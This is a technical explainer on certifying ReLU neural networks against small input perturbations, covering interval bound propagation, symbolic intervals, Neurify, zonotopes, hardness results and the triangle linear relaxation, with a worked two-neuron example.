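# Certifying neural networks against small input changes: interval methods, linear relaxations and mixed-integer programming

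## What does it mean to prove that a network withstands small input changes?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no input change within a stated set can alter a neural network's decision. Such proofs are needed because many trained classifiers can assign an image to a different class after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, treated these inputs as a safety problem for the networks that engineers were beginning to build into cars and aircraft. Every image has infinitely many slightly changed versions. Testing can check only finitely many of them, so it cannot rule out adversarial examples, whereas a certificate covers every version in the stated set.

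*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to 2001, before the current wave of deep learning, when Zakrzewski published a method for simple networks with one hidden layer. Verifiers for non-trivial networks appeared only around 2017, when researchers began to exploit the structure of the ReLU activation function.

### The network, the perturbation set and the margin

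ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", the function max(z, 0): it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies the ReLU to every coordinate:

a₀ = x, aₖ = ReLU(Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ), f(x) = W_L a_{L−1} + b_L

The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The weights are fixed after training, so f depends only on the input. It is also piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and on each region f is a linear function plus a constant.

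The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that a certificate covers. Most of the literature uses the L∞ ball, in which each coordinate may move by at most ε from its original value. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. Verifiers usually also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The proof does not establish whether such a ball describes the changes that matter in practice.

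Let c be the correct class and j a rival. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the decision holds as long as every margin is positive. Certification then becomes a minimisation problem:

find the smallest value of f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation set and all rivals j.

The network is robust at x if the minimum margin is positive; if it is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. Because the margin is a linear function of the scores, one can fold it into the last layer to get a network with a single output, as Bunel and colleagues do. With ten classes, this gives nine minimisation problems, one for each rival class.

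Any lower bound on the minimum margin proves robustness if it is above zero, however loose it is, so a proof doesn't require the exact minimum. A single allowed input with a negative margin disproves robustness. Nearly all methods in this field therefore trade the tightness of the bound against the computation needed to find it.

Such a certificate is local, meaning that it covers only one input x and its neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which requires the network's scores for any two inputs in a large region to differ by less than a tolerance whenever the inputs are within δ of each other. To check this, a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together over a much larger domain. In 2017, their tool could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

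### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to move in [−1, 1] around the original point (0, 0). This is an L∞ ball with ε = 1. The network has two hidden neurons and one margin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
margin = 2.75 − h₁ − h₂

At the original point, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 2.75. To find the minimum over the square, we can split the square by whether each neuron's input is positive (the neuron is active) or negative (it is inactive). This gives four triangular quarters, one for each combination, and the margin is linear on each.

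| h₁ | h₂ | Part of the square | Margin there | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2.75 − 2x₁ | 0.75, where x₁ = 1 |
| active | inactive | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | 2.75 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.75, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | 2.75 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.75, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | −x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The true minimum is therefore 0.75, and the decision holds on the whole square. This minimum occurs along the entire right-hand edge, where x₁ = 1, because raising x₂ there increases h₁ by as much as it lowers h₂, so their sum stays at 2.

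Neither hidden neuron has a bias, so scaling the square scales the largest value of h₁ + h₂ by the same factor. For a ball of radius ε, the minimum margin is 2.75 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 1.375. At ε = 1.5 the decision can fail, because the input (1.5, 0) gives h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and a margin of −0.25.

Large networks have no such formula, so the threshold has to be found through repeated queries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a verifier of that name and used it this way on a prototype network that issues collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. At one input point, the verifier found a counterexample for a radius of 0.05 and proved that none exists for 0.025, so the critical radius lies between the two. Further queries at the midpoint can keep halving this interval for as long as time allows.

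### Failed attacks and finished proofs

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The usual kind uses the gradient to find the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way, moves the point back into the perturbation set if it has left, and repeats. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that set, but a failed search leaves open whether one exists.

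The small network shows why. When ε is 1.5, a counterexample exists, but a search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never finds it. Both neurons are inactive there, so the margin is flat at 2.75, the gradient is zero, and the search doesn't move. Restarting from other points would help in this case, since many of them lead downhill to (1.5, 0), but for an image with hundreds of pixels nobody can try every starting point.

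Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. They ran a strong gradient attack and an exact verifier on the same images, using networks trained to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). For one network at ε = 0.4, the attack produced errors on 39.22% of the test images, while the verifier showed that errors were possible on 48.98%. At ε = 0.1 the gaps were mostly much smaller, often a fraction of a percentage point, so a weak attack result is most misleading when the perturbations are large. The attack was also far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

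Two words describe what one can expect from a verifier. It is sound if it never calls a property proven when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is cheap: a program that answers "unknown" to every question has it. An incomplete verifier typically computes a lower bound on the margin and stops. If the bound comes out at −1, the true minimum may be −0.5 or +0.75, and the question stays open. So a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. (Usage varies a little. Bunel and colleagues reserve "unsound" for methods that can only disprove properties, which makes every attack an unsound verifier.)

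Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions undecided, though it will settle more of them with a longer limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of the field's annual contest, in which each task consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Where two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the offending input, since anybody can feed that input to the network and check the output.

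Researchers turn these verdicts into a figure for the whole network by running a verifier over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust for a given perturbation set. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

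certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues examined had an ordinary accuracy of 88.84%. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy under the gradient attack was 80.30%, while the best earlier certificates covered 58.02% of the test images, which left more than a fifth of the test set undecided. The exact verifier raised the lower bound to 75.81% and, by finding counterexamples that the attack had missed, reduced the upper bound to 75.88%. The attack had therefore overstated the network's robustness by more than four points, and the earlier certificates had understated it by almost eighteen. A low certified accuracy can result from a loose verifier as well as from a fragile network.

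### Why an exact answer can be expensive

The hand calculation went through four cases because both hidden neurons were unstable. An unstable neuron is a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive over the perturbation set. The other neurons are stable, meaning always active or always inactive, and a verifier can replace them exactly by the identity or by zero, respectively. Fixing the phase of every unstable neuron, active or inactive, makes the network and the conditions that define the case linear. Each case is then a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

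Realistic networks have too many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to check one by one. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found about 121 unstable ones per image at ε = 0.1, which allows about 10³⁶ combinations.

Many combinations of neuron phases never occur for any input. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches phase along a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the standard count, in which m hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most 2ᵐ regions and, for fixed d, at most a constant times mᵈ. A hundred neurons with two inputs therefore produce at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. For an image with several hundred inputs, the second bound does not help.

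Katz and colleagues gave the best-known reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the enumeration. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and leads to an output that also satisfies given linear constraints. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because an algorithm that solved one of them in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to solve every question in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

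The argument encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not A" is written 1 − a. The network adds up the values of the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. Deciding whether the network can reach that output therefore solves the puzzle.

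Network inputs are real numbers, however, so the proof needs a way to force them to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired a gap in this part of the original proof. The ReLU expression meant to exclude values between 0 and 1 allows all of them. For example, the clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, yet the input 0.5 makes both expressions equal to 1. The repaired version uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange also supplied a missing step in the other half of the proof, and showed that the question remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer, a single output and inputs confined to a box. This is very nearly the margin problem stated above. Certification means proving that no bad input exists, so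 it is hard for coNP, the counterpart of NP in which yes and no answers are swapped.

The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network, but it implies nothing about any particular network. The difficulty comes from choosing each ReLU's phase, so, as Sälzer and Lange note, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

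Experiments partly support this. On the collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the rest. But one of their ten properties timed out, and another timed out on 4 of 45 networks. Network size alone is a poor guide to verification time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture but different training, and verification averaged 3.5 seconds per image for the one with about 121 unstable neurons and 136 seconds for the one with about 546.

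Later work showed that the general problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough or the network has few inputs. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within a factor that grows like the logarithm of the network's size. For networks with few inputs, Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

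In the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) argues that networks can be hard to verify even when their weights are not precisely aligned. The report shows that adding small random noise to every weight of a network built from a logic puzzle almost never changes the answer. A verifier with polynomial average running time on all such noisy networks would therefore solve the puzzles too. Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

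### The families of methods

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, with little more computation than running the network. Symbolic interval propagation writes the bounds as linear expressions in the inputs, which keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ in the example depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Linear relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that contain its graph, then bounds the margin by solving a linear program or by substituting backwards through the layers. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable that must be 0 or 1 for each unstable neuron and solves the exact problem with a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits further only those that remain undecided.

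The first three are sound but incomplete, while the last two can be complete. Current tools combine them. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses backward substitution with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

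## How do interval methods bound a network's output, and what do symbolic intervals add?

Ramon Moore described interval arithmetic in a 1962 Stanford technical report on automatic error analysis. The computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity, and each operation on numbers becomes an operation on pairs of bounds. A ReLU network contains only multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so it can run on intervals almost as easily as on numbers. Certificates produced this way require the least computation in the field, but their bounds are usually the loosest.

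### Interval bound propagation

An L∞ ball is a box, which we can describe by its centre μ and its radius r, with one entry of each per input. An affine layer (the step Wx + b) turns the box into a new one:

μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An output is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Each input therefore adds its own radius times the absolute value of its weight to the output's radius. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

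In the running example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Each hidden neuron combines them with weights of 1 or −1, so its value before the ReLU has centre 0 and radius 2, or [−2, 2]. The ReLU maps this interval to [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The margin, 2.75 − h₁ − h₂, then has centre 0.75 and radius 2, so it lies in [−1.25, 2.75].

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.75. The interval upper bound on h₁ + h₂ is 4, twice its real maximum. For a ball of radius ε, the interval lower bound on the margin is 2.75 − 4ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.6875, half the true threshold of 1.375.

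Each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, while an ordinary forward pass needs one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, therefore estimate that computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. They switch from lower and upper bounds to centre and radius for the affine layers, and back for the ReLUs, because multiplying the bounds directly would take four matrix multiplications per layer.

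They also bound the margin directly instead of bounding the two scores and subtracting. Suppose the running example's margin came from the scores f_c = 2.75 + h₁ and f_j = 2h₁ + h₂. Separate bounds give f_c ≥ 2.75 and f_j ≤ 6, so the lower bound on the margin is −3.25. Subtracting the expressions first cancels one h₁ and restores the earlier bound of −1.25. This requires no extra computation, and Gowal and colleagues found a small but consistent benefit from it.

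### The dependency problem

Most steps in this calculation were exact. The true range of x₁ + x₂ is [−2, 2], and the true range of h₁ is [0, 2]. The error comes from adding the intervals for h₁ and h₂. The first neuron outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the second outputs 2 only at (1, −1), so no single input produces both values. The intervals don't capture this relationship between the two outputs, a limitation numerical analysts call the dependency problem.

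Interval bounds can be loose even when no neuron is unstable. For x in [−1, 1], both neurons in ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x + 2) are always active, so the difference is (x + 3) − (x + 2) = 1 for every x. But the first term lies in [2, 4] and the second in [1, 3], so interval subtraction gives [−1, 3].

Depth makes the problem worse. For example, a layer might compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with biases large enough to keep every neuron active. Applying the same weights a second time gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, apart from constants. If each input has radius 1, the true output radius is 2, but intervals give 4. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate again, so after twenty layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. (Interval bounds on a controlled system can grow in the same way from one time step to the next.) Interval bounds are often too weak to prove anything about networks trained without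 intervals in mind, though training can change this.

### ReluVal: expressions instead of numbers

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier called ReluVal. For each neuron, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper bound as linear expressions in the network's inputs, and it delays converting these expressions to numbers.

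"Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals" uses a toy steering network as an example. The distance x to another aircraft lies in [4, 6], the angle of approach y lies in [1, 5], and the steering angle must not exceed 20. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, which are both always positive, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is inconclusive because the upper bound exceeds 20. Symbolic intervals subtract the expressions themselves, which gives x + 2y. This lies in [6, 16], so the property holds.

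ReluVal handles an affine layer by combining the expressions of the layer before. For an upper bound, positive weights multiply the previous upper expressions and negative weights multiply the previous lower ones; for a lower bound it is the other way round. At each ReLU, the verifier finds the numerical range of the expressions over the input box and distinguishes three cases:

- If the neuron is always active, both expressions pass through unchanged.
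- If the neuron is always inactive, both become 0.
- If the neuron may be unstable, the lower expression becomes 0 and the upper one becomes its largest numerical value. (The upper expression can stay if it is positive on the whole box.)

The third case discards the dependence on the inputs. Wang and colleagues show that the final symbolic range always contains the true range and never extends beyond the plain interval range, though it may be the same as the interval range. In the running example, both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal replaces x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with the number 2, and the first bound on h₁ + h₂ is still 4.

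When a bound is inconclusive, ReluVal cuts the input box in half and tries again on each piece. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece to check whether that point is a counterexample. More neurons are stable on smaller boxes, so ReluVal keeps more symbolic expressions. It settles the running example with seven boxes. The table lists four of them, and the other three are mirror images of the last three rows, with x₂ negative.

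| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Neurons | h₁ + h₂ at most, symbolic | h₁ + h₂ at most, plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | both unstable | 2 | 2 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | h₁ active, h₂ unstable | 2 | 2 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | both active | 2 | 2.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | h₁ active, h₂ unstable | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every bound is below 2.75, so the margin is positive on the whole square. In the third row, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and its bound of 2 is exact.

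Plain intervals would also have finished with these seven boxes, because the true minimum of the margin is 0.75, well above zero. If the constant in the margin were 2.1 instead of 2.75, the true minimum would be 0.1. On a box of height w that touches the right-hand edge of the square, the interval bound on the sum is 2 + w, so w would have to be less than 0.1. Intervals would then need more than twenty boxes to cover that edge, while ReluVal covers the middle half of it with two boxes.

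ReluVal also uses the gradient in two ways. For each input, it computes an interval that contains the derivative of the output, counting an unstable neuron's slope as anything from 0 to 1. It then bisects the range of the input for which the largest possible derivative, multiplied by the width of the range, is greatest. If the derivative with respect to some input never changes sign, the output is monotonic in that input, so the extreme outputs occur at the ends of its range and the verifier can skip everything in between.

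In the running example, the derivative of the margin with respect to x₁ lies in [−2, 0], so only x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 need checking. At x₁ = 1, the neurons' inputs are 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, and neither can be negative. The symbolic sum is exactly 2, so the margin bound is the true minimum, 0.75, without bisection. Plain intervals on the same edge still give an upper bound of 4 for the sum.

On Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, symbolic expressions cut the average depth of the bisection tree by 49% and the running time by up to 99.99%, compared with plain intervals and bisection. Running time fell much more than depth because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Choosing cuts by gradient reduced running time by up to 96%, and using monotonicity reduced it by about 17%.

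They also proved that bisection converges, because cutting every input range into N equal pieces shrinks the overestimate at least in proportion to 1/N. But with d inputs, this produces Nᵈ boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, and 721 when it could change by two. For larger changes, the share proved safe fell quickly towards zero.

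### Neurify: lines at the unstable neurons

The same group published a successor, Neurify, later that year. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, kept the symbolic expressions but changed the rule for unstable neurons. If the neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, ReluVal bounds the output by the numbers 0 and u. Neurify uses two parallel lines:

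u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

This is a linear relaxation. Since z is an expression in the inputs, both bounds are too, so they keep part of the dependence on the inputs. (In deeper layers, where a neuron has different lower and upper expressions, each expression gets its own slope.) The largest possible error at the neuron falls from u to −lu/(u − l).

In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the slope is ½ and the largest error falls from 2 to 1. The upper bounds are

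h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1
h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1

When we add them, x₂ cancels. The sum is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.25. This bound is tighter than ReluVal's first bound by 1, but it still doesn't prove the property.

Unlike ReluVal, the new rule can give looser bounds than plain intervals, because Neurify's lower line drops below zero when z is negative, although a ReLU's output cannot. Neurify's range for the margin is [−0.25, 3.75], against [−1.25, 2.75] for ReluVal, so neither range contains the other. Only the lower end matters here, and Neurify's is tighter. In a deeper network, a looser lower bound on one neuron can loosen the upper bound on the next through a negative weight, which can weaken the final result. Wang and colleagues report that, on average, Neurify's lines removed 59.64% more of the overestimate than symbolic intervals did. On three fully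 connected digit classifiers, output ranges were less than half as wide as with plain intervals.

Neurify also replaces splits of the input box with splits on neurons. It picks an unstable neuron with a large influence on the output and considers the cases z > 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. For each case, it passes the bounds and the case condition to a linear-programming solver. If the solver finds no point where the bounds allow a violation, the property is proved for that case. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate counterexample, and Neurify runs the real network on it. If the network satisfies the property there, Neurify splits again.

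Splitting on the first neuron of the running example proves the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, with a margin of at least 0.75. In the other case, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly but h₂ is still relaxed, and the bound reaches −0.25 at the point (1, 1). The real margin there is 0.75, so the negative bound is a false alarm. Splitting this case on the second neuron gives two cases with exact expressions, both with a minimum margin of 0.75. The proof takes three cases, whereas bisection without the monotonicity shortcut takes seven boxes.

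The number of neuron splits depends on the unstable neurons rather than on the number of inputs, so this approach is better suited to images. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 images, using a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. With changes of up to five grey levels per pixel, the linear bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced that to 12. With changes of up to ten levels, the bounds alone left all 100 undecided, and splitting reduced that to 90.

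The largest network tested with Neurify was a steering model for a self-driving car, with 30,000 inputs and over 10,000 ReLUs. The property to prove was that the steering angle would not deviate by more than 30 degrees. For changes of one grey level, Neurify proved this for five of ten images, within an hour each. For two levels, it proved the property for one image and found counterexamples for two. For five levels, it proved the property for none and found counterexamples for seven. A tighter bound would not have helped in the cases with counterexamples, because the network does violate the property there.

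### Zonotopes

Zonotopes instead track dependence between neurons through shared noise symbols η₁, η₂, …, each of which can be anything in [−1, 1]. Each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of these symbols, so two neurons that depend on the same input vary together.

Gehr and colleagues introduced this approach to neural networks in 2018 with a verifier called AI2. According to *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), the work on AI2 was the first to show that a verifier can use any family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, provided that there are sound rules for pushing a shape through an affine layer and through a ReLU. Computer scientists had long used this general technique, called abstract interpretation, to analyse ordinary programs.

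Affine layers are exact for zonotopes, since one only has to add up coefficients. An unstable ReLU requires an approximation. The rule in DeepZ, a successor to AI2, replaces the neuron's input ẑ by

λẑ + μ + μ·η_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l))

The new noise symbol covers the gap between the same two parallel lines that Neurify uses. (The letter μ here is half the height of that gap and has nothing to do with the centre of a box.) In the running example, x₁ = η₁ and x₂ = η₂, while λ and μ are both ½:

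h₁ = ½η₁ + ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₃
h₂ = ½η₁ − ½η₂ + ½ + ½η₄

The sum is η₁ + 1 + ½η₃ + ½η₄, which lies between −1 and 3. This is exactly Neurify's range.

With more layers, the two methods can give different bounds. Suppose that a second hidden layer computes ReLU(h₁ + 3) and ReLU(h₁ + 2), both always active, and that the output is their difference, which is always 1. In the zonotope, both neurons contain the same ½η₃, which cancels, giving exactly 1. Neurify has a lower and an upper expression for h₁ that differ by 1. Its upper bound on the output combines the upper expression for the first neuron with the lower one for the second, and its lower bound does the reverse, so it gets [0, 2]. This is the dependency problem again, except that the neurons now share an approximation error instead of an input. The zonotope avoids it but needs one more noise symbol for every unstable neuron, so its expressions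 grow with depth.

Approximation errors that do not cancel still accumulate. Singh and colleagues give the example of a small network with two hidden layers whose first output always exceeds its second. DeepZ cannot prove this because its bounds only guarantee that the first output is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6. The proof succeeds only after a solver tightens the bounds in the second hidden layer and then on the outputs, which shows that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3.

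DeepZ nonetheless handled much larger networks than ReluVal and Neurify did. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reports 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, with an average running time of 133 seconds.

### Measured speed

In 2018, new verifiers were usually compared with Reluplex, the solver-based verifier of Katz and colleagues, on its collision-avoidance benchmark. The benchmark has 45 networks with five inputs each. The ReluVal and Neurify papers report results for fifteen properties of these networks, ten of them from the Reluplex paper. For five of the fifteen, the table gives the total time in seconds across all the networks to which the property applies.

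| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 (timeout) | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

On the first property, Reluplex had run for more than five days without an answer, while ReluVal finished in about four hours. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the speed-up varied widely between properties. ReluVal was barely faster on property 2 and more than 24,000 times faster on property 12. It was more than 100 times faster on eight of the fifteen properties. Neurify was from about 7 to almost 149,000 times as fast as Reluplex, and from 0.8 times (slightly slower, on property 12) to 45 times as fast as ReluVal.

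Part of the gain comes from using several processor cores at once, which ReluVal can do because it checks each box independently. This is difficult with a solver like Reluplex. The benchmark also has only five inputs, which suits bisection unusually well. These figures therefore show that bounding and splitting can beat a general search on small control networks, but they are much weaker evidence about image classifiers.

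### What intervals can and cannot certify

Intervals take little computation, so networks on which they are also accurate would be useful. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such networks exist. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region match the true range of f to within δ.

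The theorem is possible because interval bounds depend partly on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. On the input interval [0, 1], interval analysis gives the bounds [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

The construction cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network adds up "bumps", which are functions that equal 1 on a rectangle of grid points and fall to 0 just outside it. The network then clips the total at 1, which keeps the slice's interval error below the slice's height. At most four slices contribute any error.

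However, the number of possible rectangles grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could build this network for images. Baader and colleagues say that they prove only that such a network exists and offer no training method. Zi Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that translating arbitrary networks into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard, so converting existing networks isn't a practical alternative in general.

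A result from the same laboratory two years later seems to conflict with this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with a positive label for the middle point and negative labels for the outer two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust around each point for every radius below 1, and a network with one hidden layer can achieve this. But no ReLU network of any size or shape allows intervals to prove this robustness for all those radii.

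The proof begins with the points −1 and 1, where the regions of opposite sign meet. A network's output is continuous, so it must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, some interval strictly between them has interval bounds that include this value. So some interval inside (−1, 1) has bounds that include zero, even though the true output is positive throughout. The interval proof therefore fails for some radius below 1.

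The two theorems are compatible. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| has the right sign around all three points. For a radius of 0.9, f stays at least 0.1 away from zero, so Baader's theorem with δ = 0.05 gives a network that intervals can certify. The same argument gives a network for any fixed radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the wide gap between ordinary and certified accuracy on image data, but that seems too strong, since the theorem applies only when the perturbation sets are allowed to grow until they touch.

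Their second theorem does not require touching regions, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced 2 apart on a line, with labels alternating between +1 and −1. For a radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust around all the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

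The reason is the dependency problem in its simplest form. A neuron that switches on at some position stays on for everything to one side of it, so later neurons must cancel the slopes of earlier ones to make the output zigzag. The true slopes cancel, but the interval computation adds their absolute values, and by one end of the row the sum is too large to prove anything. A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. Zi Wang and colleagues showed that networks with two hidden layers can approximate continuous functions and still have accurate interval bounds.

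## How do linear relaxations give tighter bounds?

An unstable ReLU has a tighter linear relaxation than the two parallel lines Neurify uses. Most later methods either solve this tighter relaxation directly or approximate it with much less computation.

### The triangle relaxation

Consider a ReLU with output h whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Its graph has two straight pieces, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). A third line, from (l, 0) to (u, u), closes a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

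h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality holds because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues point out that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph. Therefore, no further linear inequality in z and h alone can tighten it.

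The triangle has an area of −lu/2, half that of the parallelogram between Neurify's lines. Halving both l and u cuts the area to a quarter, so a verifier needs tight bounds on a neuron's input before it can compute a tight relaxation of the neuron.

### A linear program for the whole network

Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the network into a set of linear constraints. The affine layers and stable neurons become equations, and the L∞ ball becomes inequalities. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program. Every input in the ball, together with the neuron values it produces, satisfies the constraints, so the program's minimum cannot exceed the true minimum. If the program's minimum is positive, the network is robust on the ball.

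In the running example, the upper sides of the triangles are the same as Neurify's upper lines, so h₁ + h₂ is again at most x₁ + 2, hence at most 3, and the smallest margin is −0.25. This is halfway between the interval bound of −1.25 and the true minimum of 0.75. The program reaches −0.25 at, for example, the input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, although both neurons actually output 1 there. For a ball of radius ε, h₁ + h₂ is at most 3ε, so the margin is at least 2.75 − 3ε. This proves robustness for every ε below about 0.917. Intervals prove it only for ε below 0.6875, and the network is actually robust for ε below 1.375.

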